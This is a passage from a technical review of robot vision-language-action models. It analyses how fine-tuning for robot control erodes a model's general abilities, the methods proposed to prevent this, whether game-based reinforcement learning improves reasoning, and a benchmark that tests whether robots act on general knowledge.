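| PaliGemma | small head | frozen | 22.2 | 53.2 |
| PaliGemma | small head | trained | 70.1 | 0 |
| PaliGemma | action expert | trained | 70.2 | 10.8 |

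With the small head, freezing the VLM cut control performance by more than half for both VLMs, but training the VLM reduced its general score to zero. The action expert partly protected the VLM even though its gradients reached the VLM, probably because the expert's own weights could take on part of the learning. The protection was still weak, as Qwen's MMMU score fell from 53.7% to 30.5%, compared with about 22% for guessing.

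Zhang and colleagues conclude that larger VLMs are less prone to forgetting, since Qwen kept 51% of its general score with the action expert and PaliGemma kept 20%. However, they trained PaliGemma at five times the learning rate. Li and colleagues found that a tenfold increase could turn slight forgetting into severe forgetting, so the learning rate may explain as much of the gap as model size does.

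The table doesn't include a frozen VLM with a full action expert, which might control a robot better than one with a small head. Driess and colleagues tried that combination on a real two-armed robot, and it scored 0% at folding shirts. They attribute this to the VLM never having trained on robot data, which left its internal vectors without information that precise control requires. *Are Foundation Models the Route to Full-Stack Transfer in Robotics?*, a review by Stulp, Bustamante and colleagues (2026), describes the same trade-off, in which freezing prevents damage to the VLM but also stops it and the expert from adapting to each other.

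### Knowledge insulation

Knowledge insulation, which Driess and colleagues proposed in May 2025, lets the VLM keep learning but blocks gradients from the action expert. It blocks them in the attention layers, the only place where the VLM and the expert exchange information.

An attention layer computes three vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. The inner product of one token's query with another token's key gives a score. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output for the token is the weighted average of the values. Write Q, K and V for the queries, keys and values, with the subscript b for the VLM (the "backbone") and a for the action expert. The output for the expert's tokens is

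(P_ab, P_aa) = softmax( Q_a sg(K_b)ᵀ , Q_a K_aᵀ )

E_a = P_ab sg(V_b) + P_aa V_a

P_ab holds the weights that the expert's tokens place on the VLM's tokens, and P_aa holds the weights they place on one another. The stop-gradient operator, sg, leaves x unchanged when the network computes its output, but training treats sg(x) as a constant when computing gradients.

Suppose an action token scores 2 with an image token that shows a cup and 0 with another action token. Softmax turns these scores into weights of 0.88 and 0.12, so the output is 0.88 times the cup's value plus 0.12 times the other value. The stop-gradient doesn't change this output. If the resulting movement is wrong, training can change the expert's query to pick out something other than the cup, but it can't change how the VLM represents the cup. In the example with one weight, h would stay at 1 and u would rise to 1.

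The VLM's tokens never attend to the action expert's tokens, so information flows only from the VLM to the expert. The flow-matching loss changes only the expert because its gradients are blocked from reaching the VLM. Driess and colleagues could therefore set the loss's weight to 1 instead of tuning it against the language loss.

Driess and colleagues write that blocking the gradient makes sense "if and only if" the VLM also learns to predict actions directly. Otherwise nothing teaches it what matters for control, and it is little better than a frozen VLM. They therefore train the VLM to predict the same movements as action tokens using FAST, which describes each joint's path as a sum of slow and fast waves, rounds the strengths of the waves, and gives frequent combinations their own tokens. The expert cannot attend to these tokens, because it could then copy the answer during training.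 On the robot, only the expert produces movements, which avoids the delay of generating tokens. π0-FAST, which generates them, needs about 750 milliseconds for one second of movement.

The third ingredient is co-training on captions, image questions and object-locating examples.

### What the ablations measured

Driess and colleagues compared this recipe with versions missing one or more parts, mostly on real robots and with ten attempts per task.

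In one test, the robot had to open a drawer in an unfamiliar kitchen, put three objects inside and close it. The full recipe did best. π0 had trouble following the instructions, as did a version that trained on action tokens but had no stop-gradient to block the expert's gradients. That version also did well on a simpler task, clearing a table. It did worse when the training data came from many kinds of robot, and its ability to follow instructions then depended heavily on the general data. With the stop-gradient, removing the general data made the robot only slightly worse at clearing the table.

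Insulation and co-training therefore seem able to partly replace each other in helping a model follow instructions, but not in helping it recognize unfamiliar things. When a mobile robot had to put objects absent from its training data into a drawer, the general data mattered most.

Insulation also sped up learning. π0 needed 7.5 times as many training steps to reach a similar level on the table task, while the extra loss in the new recipe added only about 20% to the computation per step. The recipe's advantage was smaller on other benchmarks. On DROID, a set of tabletop tasks with unseen objects, it scored 0.55, compared with 0.49 for π0 and 0.45 for π0-FAST, each with an uncertainty of 0.09. On the longest LIBERO tasks, it completed 85.8%, compared with 85.2% for π0.

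None of these experiments gave the VLM an ordinary test of general ability before and after training. Driess and colleagues infer that the VLM kept its knowledge because the robot followed instructions and handled unfamiliar objects. That inference is weak because a robot can ignore instructions for reasons other than lost knowledge. For example, if the training recordings always show the same task in the same kitchen, a model can learn to act on the image alone. Driess and colleagues suspect this explains the remaining failures.

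π0-FAST followed instructions well in these experiments, but the version that Aissi and colleagues tested had lost most of PaliGemma's ability to answer questions about photographs. If the two versions are similar, a model can lose that ability and still follow an instruction such as "put the spoon in the bin", so good instruction following doesn't show that the ability was retained.

The stop-gradient protects the language model only from the action expert's gradients. OpenVLA and π0-FAST have no action expert, yet both lost most of their general ability from learning to predict action tokens. Knowledge insulation requires the same training, so if an insulated model keeps its general abilities, the co-training data is probably the main reason.

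π0.5 may not be a fair test of knowledge insulation, because accounts of its training differ. It did about as badly as π0-FAST in Aissi and colleagues' tests and scored 18.7% on MMMU in Zhang and colleagues' comparison. Zhang and colleagues list it as a model with knowledge insulation, but Stulp and colleagues describe it as an earlier, two-stage design in which the VLM first learned action tokens and then trained together with a new expert, with gradients flowing through both. They treat the insulated version as a separate model.

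Other developers have adopted the method anyway. In *LabVLA*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-4B on FAST tokens and then attached an insulated action expert to control a robot that carries out laboratory procedures in simulation.

Stulp and colleagues describe a stricter separation, in which the VLM marks the camera image with, for example, a path or a grasping point, and a separate controller acts on the marked image. Gradients from the controller cannot reach the VLM. One such system, OG-VLA, outperformed π0-FAST and π0.5 on a simulated benchmark with new objects and scenes. OG-VLA still requires fine-tuning the VLM to produce the marks, which could itself cause forgetting.

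### A frozen copy beside a trainable one

Yu and colleagues saw a steep decline in their co-training experiment and concluded that one set of weights shouldn't do both jobs. Their model, TwinBrainVLA, contains two copies of the same VLM, a frozen "left brain" and a trainable "right brain". ChatVLA applies a similar idea inside a single model by using separate feed-forward layers.

Both copies process the camera image and the instruction. At each layer, the left copy runs exactly as in the original VLM. The right copy computes its queries as usual but looks them up in a longer list, which joins the keys and values of both copies:

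K_joint = [ sg(K_L) ; K_R ]

V_joint = [ sg(V_L) ; V_R ]

output = softmax( Q_R K_jointᵀ / √d ) V_joint

Here d is the length of each key vector. If the image shows a spoon, the right copy can use its own altered representation of the spoon, the left copy's original one, or a mixture. The left copy never uses the right copy's representations. A flow-matching expert then takes the right copy's output as input, and the movement loss trains both the expert and the right copy. Yu and colleagues use no general data, because the left copy can't lose its original abilities.

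The table gives success rates on SimplerEnv, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm performs four tasks. Each average comes from 480 attempts.

| Model | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|
| One trainable VLM | 52.5 | 55.2 |
| TwinBrainVLA | 58.4 | 64.5 |
| Two copies, both trainable | 49.0 | 58.8 |

The gain is about three standard errors with Qwen3-VL-4B and about 1.8 with Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Extra computing capacity doesn't explain either gain, because two trainable copies did worse than TwinBrainVLA, and single trainable VLMs from the same two families, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, scored only 44.8% and 56.3%.

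It is less clear whether the original VLM's general knowledge explains the gains. With Qwen2.5-VL-3B, most of the improvement came from stacking a green block on a yellow one, where success rose from 9.3% to 31.5%. Success rates for placing a carrot on a plate and an eggplant in a basket each fell by three to four points. Stacking blocks depends more on precision than on general knowledge, so the frozen copy may have helped mainly by supplying stable visual features.

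A test with a real robot arm came closer to measuring general knowledge. The robot learned to put red, green and blue blocks in a box and was then told to do the same with a yellow one. TwinBrainVLA succeeded in 15 of 30 attempts, the single-VLM version in 9 and π0.5 in 13. The gap between the first two is about 1.6 standard errors. None of the models could reliably put all four blocks away, succeeding in 3, 0 and 2 of 30 attempts respectively.

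TwinBrainVLA keeps every general ability of the original VLM, but only because it includes a frozen copy of that model. The right copy, which controls the robot, is trained only on robot data and has probably lost as much general ability as any other model trained that way. The robot must also run two VLMs at once. To avoid this, Yu and colleagues trained a single VLM to imitate the right copy's internal vectors. It reached 58.4% with Qwen3-VL-4B, about one standard error above the ordinary version, but it no longer had a frozen copy to answer questions.

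### A second pathway for vision

Zhang and colleagues wanted to avoid both freezing and extra data. They argue that a VLM forgets because a single visual pathway has to both recognize objects and guide movement. The primate brain divides this work between a ventral stream, which identifies objects, and a dorsal stream, which handles location and movement. Their Unified Action Model (UAM) adds a "dorsal expert" to the usual VLM and action expert.

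Zhang and colleagues built their model from BAGEL, which can both interpret and generate images. BAGEL's interpreting half became the VLM, and its image-generating half became the dorsal expert. The action expert draws on both. Besides the movement loss, a second loss trains the dorsal expert to predict how the scene will look later. They trained all the weights together for 30,000 steps on 3,000 demonstrations from a two-armed robot, without blocking any gradients or mixing in questions about images.

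| Test | BAGEL | UAM | Raw retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 55.3 | 53.7 | 97% |
| MME (out of 2,800) | 2388 | 2289 | 96% |
| MMBench | 85.0 | 83.7 | 98% |
| MM-Vet (open-ended questions) | 67.2 | 63.4 | 94% |
| MathVista (mathematics with images) | 73.1 | 68.2 | 93% |

UAM has by far the best retention of any model in this report that trained all its weights on robot data alone. The true loss may be smaller. The frozen Qwen in the CALVIN experiment, which also used BAGEL's weights, scored 53.7% on MMMU, 2354 on MME and 85.2% on MMBench. Against that baseline, UAM lost nothing on MMMU and less than 3% on the other two.

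The experiment doesn't show that the second pathway caused the retention, because the models trained on different data. The model without a dorsal expert, which kept only half of its general score, trained on simulated CALVIN tasks, while UAM trained on recordings of a real robot. Zhang and colleagues also tested dorsal experts that started from random weights, from a copy of the VLM, or from BAGEL's generator without the image-prediction loss. They compared these versions on robot tasks but reported general scores only for the design that did best, so a much simpler version might have preserved the VLM equally well on the same recordings.

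The designs did perform differently in the robot tests. On the real robot, the model did worse with a dorsal expert that had random weights than with no dorsal expert. With BAGEL's generator and the image-prediction loss, it had the best average on unfamiliar objects and instructions, and in several tests it did nearly as well with the VLM frozen. The dorsal expert therefore seems to supply much of the information needed for control, as it must if the explanation is right.

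UAM is also large and slow. Its two 7-billion-parameter halves and 2-billion-parameter action expert take 1.5 seconds to produce one set of movements, compared with 0.25 seconds for π0.5. Most of the delay comes from the size of the VLM, since the same model without a dorsal expert still takes 1.3 seconds. The design also needs a VLM that has a matching image generator, so Zhang and colleagues didn't build a PaliGemma version.

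### The case for letting the gradients through

In *Should the Action Expert Train the VLM?* (November 2026), Hancock, Li and colleagues questioned whether developers should insulate the VLM at all. They pointed out that the 2025 experiments always combined insulation with action tokens, so they couldn't show which of the two produced the benefits.

Hancock and colleagues varied the two factors separately. They either trained the VLM to predict action tokens or didn't, and they either blocked the expert's gradients (insulation) or let them through (coupling), which gave four versions of each model. All four versions also trained on image-and-text data, which made up about half of the training batches for driving. The driving model combined Qwen3-VL-2B with an expert that plans the next 6.4 seconds as a series of accelerations and curvatures.

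One test measured the average distance between the planned path and the path a real car had taken. Without action tokens, coupling cut this distance by 26% on 1,434 ordinary scenes and by 24% on 273 unusual ones. With action tokens, coupling and insulation performed about the same, though insulation was slightly better on the ordinary scenes.

These results support Driess and colleagues' condition that an insulated VLM also be trained on action tokens. Action tokens and the expert's gradients both teach the VLM what control requires, and insulation blocks the gradients.

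In the other test, the model drove a simulated car through 827 scenes, five times each, so that its errors affected what happened next. Hancock and colleagues also changed the order of training in some runs, with the VLM or the expert training alone for 100,000 of the 300,000 steps. The table shows the average percentage of the route completed and, in brackets, the percentage of drives with a collision that was the car's fault.

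| Training order | Action tokens | Insulated | Coupled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both together | yes | 60.0 (8.7) | 70.3 (9.0) |
| Both together | no | 42.5 (18.7) | 60.1 (12.7) |
| VLM first | yes | 64.8 (7.6) | 64.6 (11.7) |
| VLM first | no | 55.5 (14.1) | 58.7 (10.6) |
| Expert first | yes | 59.7 (6.1) | 62.5 (9.7) |
| Expert first | no | 53.8 (18.2) | 60.4 (13.9) |

When the VLM and action module trained together, coupling them increased driving progress by about 17% with action tokens and 40% without them. The benefit nearly vanished when the VLM first learned action tokens on its own, which is the order *LabVLA* uses. With action tokens and staged training, cars with coupled models got about as far or slightly farther but caused more collisions.

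If early noise from the expert's random weights were the main danger, training the expert first for 100,000 steps should have helped the coupled models. Instead, progress fell from 70.3% to 62.5% with action tokens and stayed at about 60% without them. In this experiment, at least, gradients from a new expert did no visible harm to driving. The comparison is imperfect because the VLM received 200,000 updates in one case and 300,000 in the other, and each result comes from a single training run.

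The results on robot arms were similar. Hancock and colleagues trained MolmoAct2, the successor to MolmoAct, and a copy of the π0.5 design, and tested each version 50 times on three simulated kitchen tasks. The scores include partial credit for steps such as reaching or lifting an object.

| Version | π0.5 design | MolmoAct2 |
|---|---|---|
| Insulated, action tokens | 19.5 | 22.0 |
| Coupled, action tokens | 30.7 | 24.3 |
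| Insulated, no action tokens | 10.3 | 14.5 |
| Coupled, no action tokens | 32.9 | 36.5 |

Coupling scored higher than insulation in every pairing, and the coupled models did best without action tokens. But each task used one fixed instruction, so a robot that ignored language could still have scored well. In the 2025 experiments, insulation had its clearest advantage in tests where the robot had to choose the right object from the instruction. These findings could both be true if coupling improves movement and insulation helps the robot follow instructions. The scores are also low in absolute terms. A published π0.5 checkpoint, pretrained on more than 10,000 hours of robot data, scored 40.0% on the same benchmark, while the copy was trained mostly on a 350-hour dataset.

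### Driving rationales as a test of the VLM

Hancock and colleagues tested the VLM's own output by evaluating the short rationale that the driving model writes before it plans a path. The rationale covers the relevant road users and what the car should do. A separate classifier, Lingo-Judge, compared each rationale with a reference and passed those it scored above 0.5.

When both parts trained together with action tokens, 64.7% of the insulated model's rationales passed on ordinary scenes, compared with 64.9% of the coupled model's. Without action tokens, the coupled model did better, at 63.5% against 56.6%, a gap larger than the uncertainty of about 2.6 points on each score. In the staged runs without tokens, the insulated models were ahead by one or two points, which is within the noise. On the unusual scenes, the uncertainty was about six points, and neither approach led consistently.

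Writing these rationales is a narrow skill that the training data taught directly. A VLM could lose its ability to do algebra, understand French or read charts and still write that the car should slow down for a pedestrian. Hancock and colleagues acknowledge that the result doesn't show whether the VLM kept its broader abilities. They give no scores on general tests such as MMMU, either for the trained models or for the original Qwen3-VL-2B. These scores matter because Hancock and colleagues trained the language model at a peak learning rate of 10⁻⁴, ten times the rate that caused severe forgetting in Li and colleagues' run without general data. The general examples may have prevented such forgetting, but Hancock and colleagues didn't test this.

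The control results can't fill this gap. A coupled model might drive farther because its VLM lost general abilities to make room for control, or it might drive farther with those abilities intact, and its progress along a route would look the same in both cases.

Evidence from other models suggests that training on general data matters more than whether the action expert's gradients reach the VLM. Fan and colleagues' co-trained NEO-VLA kept nearly all of its general scores even though those gradients reached its VLM. The Qwen model with an action expert in Zhang and colleagues' CALVIN experiment had neither insulation nor general data, and it lost half of its general score. However, the two experiments used different VLMs and different robot data. A direct test would compare Hancock and colleagues' four versions, trained with and without the image-and-text data, with the original model on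 the same general tests.

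## Can interactive training improve general reasoning?

So far, the best outcome for a robot model has been to keep all of its general reasoning and language abilities. Some researchers hope that interactive training could improve them. Children learn to plan and to judge space partly by playing and handling objects, so a model that learns to act might also pick up skills that help with geometry or algebra. Most of the evidence comes from simple games.

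### Snake and visual mathematics

*Play to Generalize* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2025) used RL to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B on two games. In its version of Snake, two snakes compete for apples on a 10 × 10 board. The model receives a picture of the board and a list of coordinates, reasons in words, and then names the best next move and any moves that would kill its snake. In Rotation, it sees a 3D object before and after a turn and decides whether the turn was 90° or 180°. A correct answer earns a reward of 1, and a correctly formatted reply earns 0.1. Training used 36,000 examples of each game and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶.

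The resulting model, ViGaL, never trained on mathematics problems. The table compares it with the original model and with MM-Eureka, which was trained from the same original model with RL on mathematics problems.

| Test | Original | ViGaL | MM-Eureka |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista (mathematics with images) | 68.0 | 71.9 | 73.0 |
| MathVerse (mathematics with images) | 49.0 | 52.4 | 50.3 |
| MathVision (mathematics with images) | 26.0 | 27.5 | 26.9 |
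| GeoMath (geometry) | 44.0 | 51.0 | 53.1 |
| Geometry3K (geometry) | 45.6 | 63.3 | 3.8 |
| CLEVR-Math (arithmetic about 3D scenes) | 74.6 | 91.9 | 98.4 |
| Super-CLEVR (harder 3D scenes) | 35.2 | 71.4 | 60.1 |
| MMMU (college subjects) | 54.3 | 58.0 | 55.8 |

The gains on 3D scenes and Geometry3K are far too large to be due to chance. The gains on the three mathematics tests are between 1.5 and 3.9 points. The largest of these, on MathVista, is about 1.9 standard errors if the test had its usual 1,000 questions. The MMMU gain is about 1.6 standard errors. The average on a separate set of general visual tests fell only slightly, from 72.4 to 72.2. The largest loss was three points, on scanned documents.

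Xie and colleagues point out that ViGaL beats MM-Eureka by 28.7 points on geometry. Almost all of that gap comes from MM-Eureka's 3.8% on Geometry3K, where the original model scored 45.6%, so MM-Eureka probably gave its answers in a form the scoring program rejected. On the other six mathematics, geometry and 3D tests, each model scores higher on three. Training on Snake and Rotation seems to have helped about as much as training on mathematics problems, which is still surprising.

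Further runs on Snake alone show which parts of the training mattered. Each column averages the tests of one kind.

| Training on Snake | Mathematics | Geometry | 3D scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 47.7 | 44.8 | 54.9 |
| RL, full method | 49.4 | 55.0 | 82.6 |
| RL without reasoning hints | 48.0 | 50.1 | 80.4 |
| RL with text only, no pictures | 48.5 | 50.3 | 80.1 |
| RL with random moves marked as correct | 47.5 | 47.5 | 55.4 |
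| SFT on the same game data | 38.0 | 32.1 | 71.5 |

The gains nearly disappeared when random moves were marked as correct, so the model needed accurate feedback about its moves. Practice at writing in the required format doesn't explain the gains.

The hints are instructions in the prompt, such as to find the nearest apple by counting the steps across and up. Training on Snake without them raised the mathematics average by only 0.3 points. Xie and colleagues write that the model saw no equations during RL, but one of the Rotation hints recommends a rotation matrix and gives a worked example. The example wrongly labels the anticlockwise turn from (3, 1) to (−1, 3) as clockwise. The Rotation hints mattered less, since a model trained on Rotation without them still gained 1.2 points in mathematics and 10 in geometry.

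SFT on the same game data lowered the mathematics score by 9.7 points and the geometry score by 12.7. If the SFT run used a higher learning rate than the RL run, as SFT often does, that may explain part of the drop. SFT on Rotation lowered the mathematics score by 3.7 points but raised the geometry score by 2.7.

### Sokoban, Tetris and planning

*LMGAME-BENCH* (2025) tests transfer from multi-turn games. Its developers used RL to train Qwen2.5-7B, a text-only model, on small versions of Sokoban and Tetris. In Sokoban, the player pushes a box onto a target and can't pull it back. The Tetris version has two kinds of block and a board four squares wide. The model reads the board as rows of symbols, writes brief reasoning and gives its moves in words.

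| Test | Original | After Sokoban | After Tetris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, 6 × 6 board | 11.3 | 24.2 | 13.3 |
| Tetris, two kinds of block | 4.7 | 5.1 | 14.5 |
| Blocksworld, described in sentences | 64.7 | 64.1 | 66.2 |
| Blocksworld, written as lists | 17.9 | 32.7 | 21.5 |
| Blocksworld, drawn as a table | 9.0 | 29.5 | 15.2 |
| WebShop (buying items in a simulated shop) | 7.0 | 19.1 | 13.4 |
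| GSM8K (school word problems) | 89.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| BIRD (writing database queries) | 25.0 | 17.5 | 19.8 |

Blocksworld is a planning problem about rearranging a stack of blocks. After training on Sokoban, the model solved three times as many Blocksworld problems presented as tables, a gain of nearly five standard errors, but it did no better on problems written in sentences. Sokoban therefore probably taught the model more about reading spatial layouts than about planning, since better planning should have helped in every format.

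Neither game improved mathematics or database queries. The developers treat BIRD as a case of no transfer, but the drop of 7.5 points after Sokoban is about two standard errors and may be a real loss. They also compared eight leading models and found that those with high scores in mathematics and coding tend to play Sokoban well. This correlation is weak evidence of transfer, because a generally stronger model does better at both and training on Sokoban didn't improve mathematics.

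Training on GSM8K alone likewise brought little or no improvement in the games or Blocksworld. A model trained on an equal mixture of Sokoban and GSM8K kept pace with the GSM8K-only model on GSM8K for the first 100 steps, then levelled off slightly below it.

A second experiment shows that the WebShop gain is less impressive than it looks. The developers trained another copy of the model on Sokoban without written reasoning and tested all the models with and without it.

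| Training on Sokoban | Reasoning in the test | Blocksworld, lists | Blocksworld, table | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | yes | 17.9 | 9.0 | 7.0 |
| With written reasoning | yes | 32.7 | 29.5 | 19.1 |
| Without written reasoning | yes | 21.2 | 15.4 | 10.5 |
| None | no | 17.3 | 12.8 | 37.9 |
| With written reasoning | no | 30.1 | 23.1 | 41.8 |
| Without written reasoning | no | 23.1 | 13.5 | 43.8 |

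On WebShop, the original model bought the right item 37.9% of the time when it acted directly and 7.0% of the time when it had to write its thoughts first. Sokoban training raised the score with written thoughts to 19.1%, about half of what the original model achieved without them. The training mostly seems to have made the model better at working in an awkward format. When the models acted directly, the gains were four to six points, at most 1.4 standard errors. The Blocksworld gains are more convincing, because the original model did badly on lists and tables whether or not it wrote its thoughts first.

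### Card games and general knowledge

Wang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Master Complex Card Games?*, tested for losses in general ability after training on card games and found some. They fine-tuned language models on 3.1 million moves from eight games, including Uno, mahjong, several kinds of poker and the Chinese game Dou Dizhu. The moves came from strong game-playing programs and, for mahjong, from expert players, and the team kept only the winning side's moves. Each prompt gives the rules, the game state and the legal moves, and the target output is only the chosen move, without reasoning. They used SFT with LoRA at rank 8 and a peak learning rate of 10⁻⁴.

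Training raised Llama-3.1-8B's win rate at Dou Dizhu against a simple rule-based opponent from 15.5% to 87.0%, and GLM-4-9B's from 13.1% to 88.2%. Wang and colleagues then tried to repair the models' general abilities with another short round of SFT on 20,000 examples each of knowledge, mathematics and coding, plus 8,000 game moves.

| Model and test | Original | After the games | After general data |
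|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 48.0 | 44.7 | 45.2 |
| Llama, Math-500 (mathematics) | 46.6 | 35.2 | 47.2 |
| Llama, HumanEval (coding) | 70.7 | 61.0 | 65.2 |
| Llama, IFEval (following instructions) | 74.7 | 74.3 | 69.0 |
| GLM, MMLU-Pro | 48.0 | 35.1 | 31.8 |
| GLM, Math-500 | 52.4 | 37.2 | 41.0 |
| GLM, HumanEval | 76.2 | 39.6 | 68.9 |
| GLM, IFEval | 69.1 | 63.4 | 56.0 |

Both models lost more than a fifth of their mathematics score, and GLM lost nearly half of its coding score. The AIME and GPQA scores are uninformative because both original models were already close to zero on AIME and close to guessing on GPQA. LoRA didn't prevent the losses, even at a low rank.

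The general data restored only some abilities. Llama's mathematics recovered fully and GLM's coding mostly recovered, while both models still played nearly as well as before. But GLM's knowledge score fell further, although a third of the general examples were about knowledge, and both models became worse at following instructions, which the general data didn't cover. Wang and colleagues didn't give the same data to the original models, which might also have improved with it, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from recovering old skills and how much from new learning.

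### What separates the gains from the losses

In the game experiments that produced gains, the model reasons in words before it acts and also expresses its moves in words. In many of the experiments that produced losses, it imitates long streams of motor commands. This suggests that interactive training helps when it gives the model practice in verbal reasoning and harms when it replaces that practice. The table compares the game results with some of the robot and video-game results.

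| Experiment | Training | Reasoning before acting | Output | Effect on general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snake | RL | yes | a move, in words | mathematics +1.7 points, geometry +10.2 |
| Snake | SFT | probably none | a move, in words | mathematics −9.7 points, geometry −12.7 |
| Sokoban | RL | yes | moves, in words | GSM8K unchanged, BIRD −7.5 points |
| Card games | SFT | none | a move, as text | mathematics −11.4 and −15.2 points |
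| Tang and colleagues' robot arm | RL | yes, at length | a position, as text | no measurable change |
| SIMA 2 | SFT, then RL | some | key presses and mouse movements | 8% to 20% lower |
| ECoT | SFT | yes, formulaic | action tokens | near-total collapse |

Keeping a model's outputs in language is clearly not enough to preserve its general abilities. The card-game models and the SFT version of the Snake model produced only text, but their mathematics scores still fell by about ten points or more. Unusual outputs also do not always cause harm. Hancock and colleagues' twin model, which wrote its movements in rare tokens, lost little general ability except on charts.

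The evidence is better for training with written reasoning. *LMGAME-BENCH* trained copies of a model with and without it, and the copy trained with reasoning did better on Blocksworld problems in list and table form, whether or not it reasoned during the test. When both reasoned during the test, it solved 29.5% of the table problems and the other copy solved 15.4%, a gap of about three standard errors. But the comparison didn't include mathematics or coding tests, and neither copy produced motor commands. ECoT collapsed despite its written reasoning, which is a reason for caution about this result.

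Training method is the explanation that best fits the table, since the models trained mainly by SFT all lost general ability. SFT on recorded moves trains a model to skip straight to an answer. But nearly all these experiments combine RL with free reasoning, which makes their effects hard to separate. An experiment could do so by training three copies of one model on the same game. One would learn by RL with reasoning, another by RL without it, and the third by SFT on the first copy's successful reasoning. Mathematics and coding tests would then show whether RL or reasoning matters. None of the experiments here makes this comparison.

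### Better ability or a better habit

A higher test score can mean that a model solves problems it couldn't solve before, or that it more often solves problems it could already solve on some attempts. Researchers distinguish the two with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is right.

RL can make a model more reliable while narrowing the range of problems it can solve. Suppose the original model solves problem A in 50% of attempts and problem B in 10%, an average of 30%. After RL, it solves A in 90% of attempts and never solves B. Its average rises to 45%, so it scores higher on an ordinary test. But with 32 attempts at each problem, the original model would almost certainly solve both (the chance for B is 97%), while the trained model would solve only A.

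Xie and colleagues found this pattern in ViGaL. It beat the original model when each had one attempt at a visual mathematics problem, but the original eventually overtook it as the number of attempts grew. At least part of ViGaL's gain is therefore more reliable use of reasoning the original could already do. ViGaL's replies also grew longer during training, and longer reasoning alone can raise scores on multi-step problems. The gains on 3D scenes look especially easy to get, since six other reasoning models built from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, none of them trained on these games, averaged between 65% and 83% on those tests, against 55% for the original.

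Results from outside interactive environments are more encouraging. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model received SFT and RL only on constraint-satisfaction logic puzzles. Its pass@k rose on hard mathematics problems, and an additional reward for unusual reasoning raised pass@32 by another seven points. Because it solved more problems within 32 attempts, the model probably learned to solve new problems, not just to solve the same ones more reliably. But the puzzles have no opponent or changing environment, so the results are weak evidence about training a model to act. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) still describes it as an open debate whether RL transfers beyond its training domain or extends what a model can solve.

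Broad gains after RL aren't specific to games. In Huan and colleagues' experiment, RL on mathematics alone improved science, coding and instruction-following. *GlyphBench* (2026) has a fairer design than the comparison of ViGaL with MM-Eureka for testing whether games teach anything that mathematics doesn't, because it trains copies of the same Qwen3.5-4B checkpoint on games, mathematics and code and then gives them identical reasoning problems. *Stratagem* (2026) argues that rewarding a model only for winning can't distinguish reasoning that transfers from tricks that work in one game. It adds a reward for abstract reasoning during self-play and reports substantial gains in mathematics, general reasoning and coding. Those gains support rewarding abstract reasoning, but not necessarily play itself.

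### How embodied are these games?

Board, card and arcade games are interactive but only loosely embodied. ViGaL's training is the furthest from acting. The model chooses one move for a board position that another program recorded and never faces the consequences, so each example is closer to a visual question with a known answer than to a game. In Sokoban, the model does face the consequences of earlier moves, but it has four possible moves, unlimited time and an exact description of the board. It never has to judge a distance from a blurry camera image, correct a slipping grip or produce dozens of movements a second. Those demands push robot developers towards action tokens and action experts, and away from reasoning in words.

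The closest robot equivalent is Tang and colleagues' model. If learning to control a robot improved general reasoning, that model's general scores would probably have risen, but they didn't measurably. Its training was short and covered a narrow set of tasks, so longer and more varied training might do more.

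## Does a model that keeps its general abilities act better?

Developers try to preserve a VLM's general abilities mainly because they expect the robot to handle new objects and instructions better. *M²-VLA* (2026), which combines information from several layers of a VLM to guide a robot, calls the preservation of semantic understanding a "fundamental prerequisite for robust manipulation". Many standard robot tests can't check whether preservation helps, because a robot can pass them without using its instructions. A useful test needs tasks in which the right action depends on general knowledge.

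### Answering questions by picking up blocks

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built such a test, *RoboSemanticBench*. (Yu also led the work on TwinBrainVLA.) A simulated two-armed robot receives a multiple-choice question, such as "What is 27 minus 17?", with the options 4, 10, 11 and 14. Each option is assigned to a block on the table, and the robot has to put the block for the correct answer in a grey zone. It always makes the same kind of movement, but the blocks' positions and the answers assigned to them change between episodes, so the robot has to work out the answer to know which block to move.

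The questions cover simple arithmetic, school word problems from GSM8K, and general knowledge. Each kind comes in a version with four blocks and a version with ten, which makes six suites. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned nine VLAs on demonstrations from a program that knew the answers, then ran 500 episodes per suite with new questions. They recorded how often the robot grasped any block (G) and how often it delivered the right one (T). With N blocks on the table,

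grounding score = (T/G − 1/N) / (1 − 1/N)

The score corrects the choice of block for chance, so 0 means random choice and 1 means perfect choice. On four-block arithmetic, π0.5 grasped a block in 98.0% of episodes and succeeded in 32.8%, so T/G is 0.335. Random choice would give 0.25, so the score is (0.335 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25), or 0.11.

| Robot model | Grasped any block | Succeeded | Average grounding score |
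|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 99.7 | 21.8 | 0.05 |
| π0 | 98.4 | 12.7 | −0.06 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 98.1 | 12.6 | −0.06 |
| QwenGR00T | 95.1 | 10.7 | −0.07 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 93.3 | 11.1 | −0.07 |
| PD-VLA | 49.5 | 9.0 | 0.03 |

A robot that always grasped a block but chose it at random would average 17.5% over the six suites, and only π0.5 did better. The questions are easy for a modestly sized language model such as Qwen3-4B, which answers over 85% of GSM8K problems correctly. The lettered blocks didn't cause the low scores either, since π0.5 and GR00T scored almost the same when Yu and colleagues replaced the blocks with toy cars, playing cards and shoes.

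Some scores are too low for random choice to explain. On general knowledge with ten blocks, QwenGR00T grasped a block in 96.8% of episodes but succeeded in only 0.6%, when choosing blocks at random should have given almost 10%. Perhaps the robot also failed to place blocks properly, or the layouts had a pattern that misled it. In arithmetic, placing errors made up only about 4% of QwenGR00T's failures after a grasp, but the error analysis doesn't cover the other subjects. The benchmark shows convincingly that most of these robots don't act on the answers, but differences between two scores below chance are much harder to interpret.

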